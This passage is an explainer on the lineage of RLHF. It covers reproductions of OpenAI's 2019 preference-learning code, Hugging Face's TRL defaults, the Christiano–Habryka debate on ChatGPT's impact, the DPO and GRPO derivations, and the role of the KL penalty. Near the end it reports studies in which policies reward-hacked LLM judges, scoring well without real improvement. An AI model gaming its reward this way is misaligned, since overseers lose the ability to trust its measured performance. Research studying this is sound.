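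It mattered little for the final performance of the smallest GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the early steps caused bigger spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model, up to 17.5 nats in one run, nearly three times the target of 6. A developer could copy every setting in the paper and still get a less stable run.

### Two attempts at summarisation

Huang's team tried the 2019 summarisation task but left it out of their reproduction, calling the training "brittle". A single run took almost four days, which would cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward rose, but the model overfitted and, unlike OpenAI's, didn't learn to copy whole sentences selectively.

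One failed run isn't much evidence against the original result. OpenAI trained its copying models using online data collection, which the public code doesn't support. The 2019 paper's offline model for Reddit posts often wrote inaccurate summaries too.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work proved easier to reproduce. In 2024, researchers rebuilt its training pipeline from scratch using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and documented more than 20 implementation details. Their models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters wrote better summaries than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released, which is not very surprising given their larger size. The more useful result is that quality improved with model size, as OpenAI had found, even though the base models and code were different.

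### What remains in TRL

TRL's current PPO code builds on that 2024 reproduction, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. Hugging Face has removed the adaptive controller, which was still in version 0.11.4, as Lambert notes. The new default is a fixed β of 0.05, the value Stiennon's team used in 2020.

| | 2019 code, descriptive writing | Early TRL defaults | TRL defaults in 2026 |
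|---|---|---|---|
| β | Starts at 0.15, then adapts | Starts at 0.2, then adapts | Fixed at 0.05 |
| KL target | 6 nats | 6 nats | None |
| Horizon | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| PPO passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value function | Shares the policy's network | Shares the policy's network | Separate model |

Reward whitening is still available but off by default. The documentation's example command trains on a dataset named after descriptiveness and sentiment, the 2019 style tasks.

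Hugging Face also tested the new code by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge, the PPO model's summaries were chosen 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model it started from. This result is a useful check that the code works, but an AI judge's choices may differ from people's.

PPO is no longer central to TRL. When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 in March 2026, the library had more than 75 training methods and about 3 million downloads a month. The company promised stable interfaces for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and several newer methods, but it marks the PPO trainer as experimental, so that interface can still change.

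### What the public code shows about OpenAI's own

OpenAI can't have used the public version of lm-human-preferences for the main experiments in the 2019 paper, because that version doesn't support the 774-million-parameter model or online data collection. OpenAI had a larger internal system, which it described in 2019 as "far more complex" than separate programs for labelling, reward modelling and fine-tuning would have been.

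Stiennon and colleagues released code in 2020 for running their summarisation models, which OpenAI also later archived. Huang's team found that this code scales the starting weights of the reward model's final layer by 1/√(layer width + 1), as the 2019 code does. The 2020 paper omits the square root, evidently by mistake. The 2020 code stops generating when the model produces an end-of-text token, while the 2019 code continues until it reaches a fixed length.

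The shared starting weights are consistent with OpenAI reusing code between the two projects. But six people worked on both papers and could have carried the same habits into new code.

There is even less evidence about which code OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues credit the earlier papers for their method, but no known public evidence shows that OpenAI trained either system with lm-human-preferences or a later version of it.

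## Whom does later work credit, and which design choices has it changed?

Later authors mostly credit the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with the method, and the 2019 paper with bringing it to language models. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues write that the 2017 paper popularised today's standard method. They cite the 2019 paper as one example of fine-tuning a language model this way, alongside Stiennon and colleagues' work and a 2022 paper from Anthropic. They also trace the method back to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also traces the method's roots to economics, along with philosophy and optimal control.

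The slides that accompany the book *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* call the 2019 paper the "first RLHF on language models". That claim is easier to defend for the paper's full combination of methods than for its use of human feedback alone. Ziegler and colleagues themselves list a 2018 project that used human ratings to improve machine translation, and Böhm's team was training a summariser on human judgements at the same time as Ziegler's.

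*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2019 work the most prominence and also did the most to replace its algorithm. It introduces the standard method as "the RLHF pipeline in Ziegler et al.", but the pipeline it describes is closer to the 2020 one, with supervised fine-tuning first and two responses per comparison. For the KL-penalised objective, it cites earlier work led by Natasha Jaques, as the 2019 paper did.

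Papers on the KL penalty itself are less consistent about whom they credit. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites both the 2019 paper and a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the penalty, while *CARE-RFT* (2026) cites only papers from 2023 and 2024. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), cites the InstructGPT paper when it introduces training with a KL penalty. These works are too few to replace a citation count, but they suggest that citations understate how widely the 2019 design spread, because authors often cite a more recent or more famous paper that used it.

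### Why OpenAI did the work, and what it may have sped up

Paul Christiano explained the team's reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always tell whether an action is good. But most researchers he talked to thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in those problems. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection and start fixing the deeper problems.

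In Christiano's account, language models were part of the plan early on. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but the results didn't justify scaling it up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, convinced that language was the most important area to study, and in 2018 he started the larger team that finished the 2019 project. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that work, and the group became a separate team, which produced the InstructGPT paper. Christiano doesn't mention Ziegler or Stiennon, though his account is mainly about who led the teams.

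Christiano also argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, replied that he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

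The two disagreed most about what would have happened otherwise. Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline since GPT-3, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He also doubted that supervised training could have replaced RLHF, because good examples are hard to produce and give less control over what a chatbot must avoid saying. Christiano answered that someone would certainly have done RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have used RLHF or something equally good. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

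Habryka's claim about the "only difference" is too strong, because ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 model, which was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Christiano's claim that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect is untested, since OpenAI never released such a version of ChatGPT. The nearest evidence is that InstructGPT was preferred to its supervised counterpart 73% of the time. That is a real advantage, but it is weak evidence of how the public would have received either model.

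Their estimates eventually came closer together. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5%, and guessed that not releasing it would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it. Christiano also conceded that much of the safety research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with models as weak as GPT-3, so the team could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

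### From the optimal policy to DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model, the value function and PPO, and it no longer requires generating new responses from the policy during training. It relies on a formula that also appears in the 2019 paper.

Ziegler and colleagues noted that, for a given reward r and penalty strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

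where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula starts from the reference model ρ and shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 0.1 more than another becomes e times (about 2.7 times) more probable relative to it than before. A response that ρ would never write keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

To see why this policy is the best one, put it into the objective from the 2019 recipe. The average reward minus the penalty then becomes

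$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The 2019 team used the formula only to measure how close PPO came to the optimal policy. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, they estimated the optimal policy's score by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. PPO was still well short of that score after training on 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap. Nobody could train a model with the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

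Rafailov and colleagues, who cite other papers for the formula, found a way around this. They took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the preferred response, y_w, and the other one, y_l. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the DPO loss:

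$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63.

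DPO keeps much of the 2019 design. It still learns from human comparisons and needs a frozen reference model, and β still sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss. DPO drops the separate reward model and instead treats the policy's own log-probabilities, compared with the reference model's, as the reward.

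The two methods share an optimum but may produce different models in practice. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO trains on new responses that the policy generates and that are then scored. In 2023, Rafailov's team compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

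The team also ran a sentiment task much like the 2019 one, using GPT-2-large and film reviews. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it, as it did in 2019. But these are old results from small models, and the PPO runs used the open trlX library, so the results are weak evidence of how PPO would perform if a large lab tuned it.

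### Replacing the value function

Other researchers kept reinforcement learning but removed the value function, which is typically another network about as large as the policy. Some baseline for judging rewards is still useful, because when every response to an easy prompt earns a high score, the training signal should come from differences between the responses' scores, not from how easy the prompt was.

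REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, makes a response more probable in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. For language models, a cheap baseline is available, because the policy can answer the same prompt several times. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, compares each response with the whole group:

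$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Leave-one-out gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33. GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO applies each answer's advantage to all its tokens and uses the same kind of clipped update as PPO.

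This saves memory and removes a network that can be hard to train. It also makes feedback coarser, because the correct early steps in a wrong answer get the same negative signal as the mistake itself. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### Rewards that a program can check

The rewards in that example come from checking an answer, with no human labels or reward model. A program can compare a final number with the known solution to a maths problem, or run code against tests. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, training with such verifiable rewards has become the dominant way to improve language models' reasoning.

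The change removes a weakness the 2019 team ran into with summaries, when labellers rewarded what was quick to check. Where a correct answer exists, a program can recognise it even if a labeller would struggle to. More careful labellers don't fully solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looking for flaws in a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF.

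But no program can check whether advice is tactful or a story is moving, so developers still need preferences for such tasks. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches RLHF with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. It also applies the KL penalty and the score to tokens as the 2019 code does.

AI judges can also supply the preferences, but this brings back over-optimisation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, then evaluated the results with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The policies showed severe reward hacking: they learned to score well with the training judge without improving in gpt-oss-120b's evaluation.

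### What happened to the KL penalty

By 2022, OpenAI had already moved from an adaptive KL coefficient, β, to a fixed one. The 2019 recipe also includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the penalty affects both the value function and the advantages. GRPO moved the penalty into the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages.

The 2019 penalty can't simply move across unchanged. If a program differentiates log(π/ρ) directly on the policy's own samples, the gradient averages to zero, because making some responses more probable must make others less so. GRPO uses a different expression for each token:

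$$\frac{\rho}{\pi} - \log\frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1$$

It has the same average as log(π/ρ) but is never negative. In the earlier example with the prompt "usually", the 2019 formula gave −0.33 for the comma and 0.64 for "would". The newer formula gives 0.06 and 0.17, so there is no longer a bonus when a token becomes less probable.

The gradient of GRPO's KL expression also points in a slightly different direction. The 2019 penalty uses the *reverse* KL, which is high when the policy writes things the reference model wouldn't. On fresh samples, the expression's gradient is on average that of the *forward* KL at each token, which is high when the policy stops writing things the reference model would.

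Some recipes for training reasoning models leave out the penalty. ByteDance dropped it in DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, and Mistral dropped it for its Magistral models the same year. Both argued that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, and Mistral didn't think the penalty was worth the compute needed to run a reference model.

Leaving out the KL penalty can work when a program can check the answers, because one of the purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave for it mostly disappears. They used it partly to keep the policy near text that the reward model could score reliably, but a program that checks a sum is no less reliable when the working looks unfamiliar. The penalty also helps preserve variety, which can matter just as much with a checkable reward.

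*CARE-RFT* argues for keeping some constraint. Models trained without a KL penalty improved more on MATH, a set of competition problems, but models trained with one better preserved their factual accuracy and their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches how often they are right. The usual penalty has no upper limit, so it can discourage the unlikely steps that a new way of solving a problem may require. If the policy gives a token a probability of one half and the reference model gives it one in a million, the penalty for that token alone is about 13 nats, which can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

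The penalty also helped in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which trained models to write code using signals such as their own confidence as the reward. This kind of training tends to collapse, with responses getting shorter and less varied. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a penalty with a β of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse, leaving longer and more varied responses at the end of training than with no penalty.

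The evidence for the KL penalty is worse on its most important purpose in 2019, stopping the policy from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter judge, comparing β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger evaluator, was similar at every setting. A penalty can still prevent the kind of gibberish Ziegler's team saw without one. But fluent text can exploit a judge too, and a KL penalty does little to discourage text that the reference model might plausibly have written.

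Another option is to keep the penalty but let the reference model change. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning more briefly, which can teach it to stop thinking too early. To prevent this, the training penalises drift from a recent copy of the policy and periodically replaces that copy with the current policy. The penalty then limits how fast the model drifts, but no longer how far it can get from the starting model.

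*ARMOR* (2026) found that a refreshed reference didn't prevent collapse when training continued from the best model so far. It attributes this to reverse KL not penalising a model for abandoning good solutions. If the reference model uses four methods equally often and the policy switches entirely to one, the reverse KL is just log 4, or about 1.4 nats. With β at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.014, which is trivial next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Raising β to 1.0 didn't work well either, because the penalty then discouraged every change, including useful ones.
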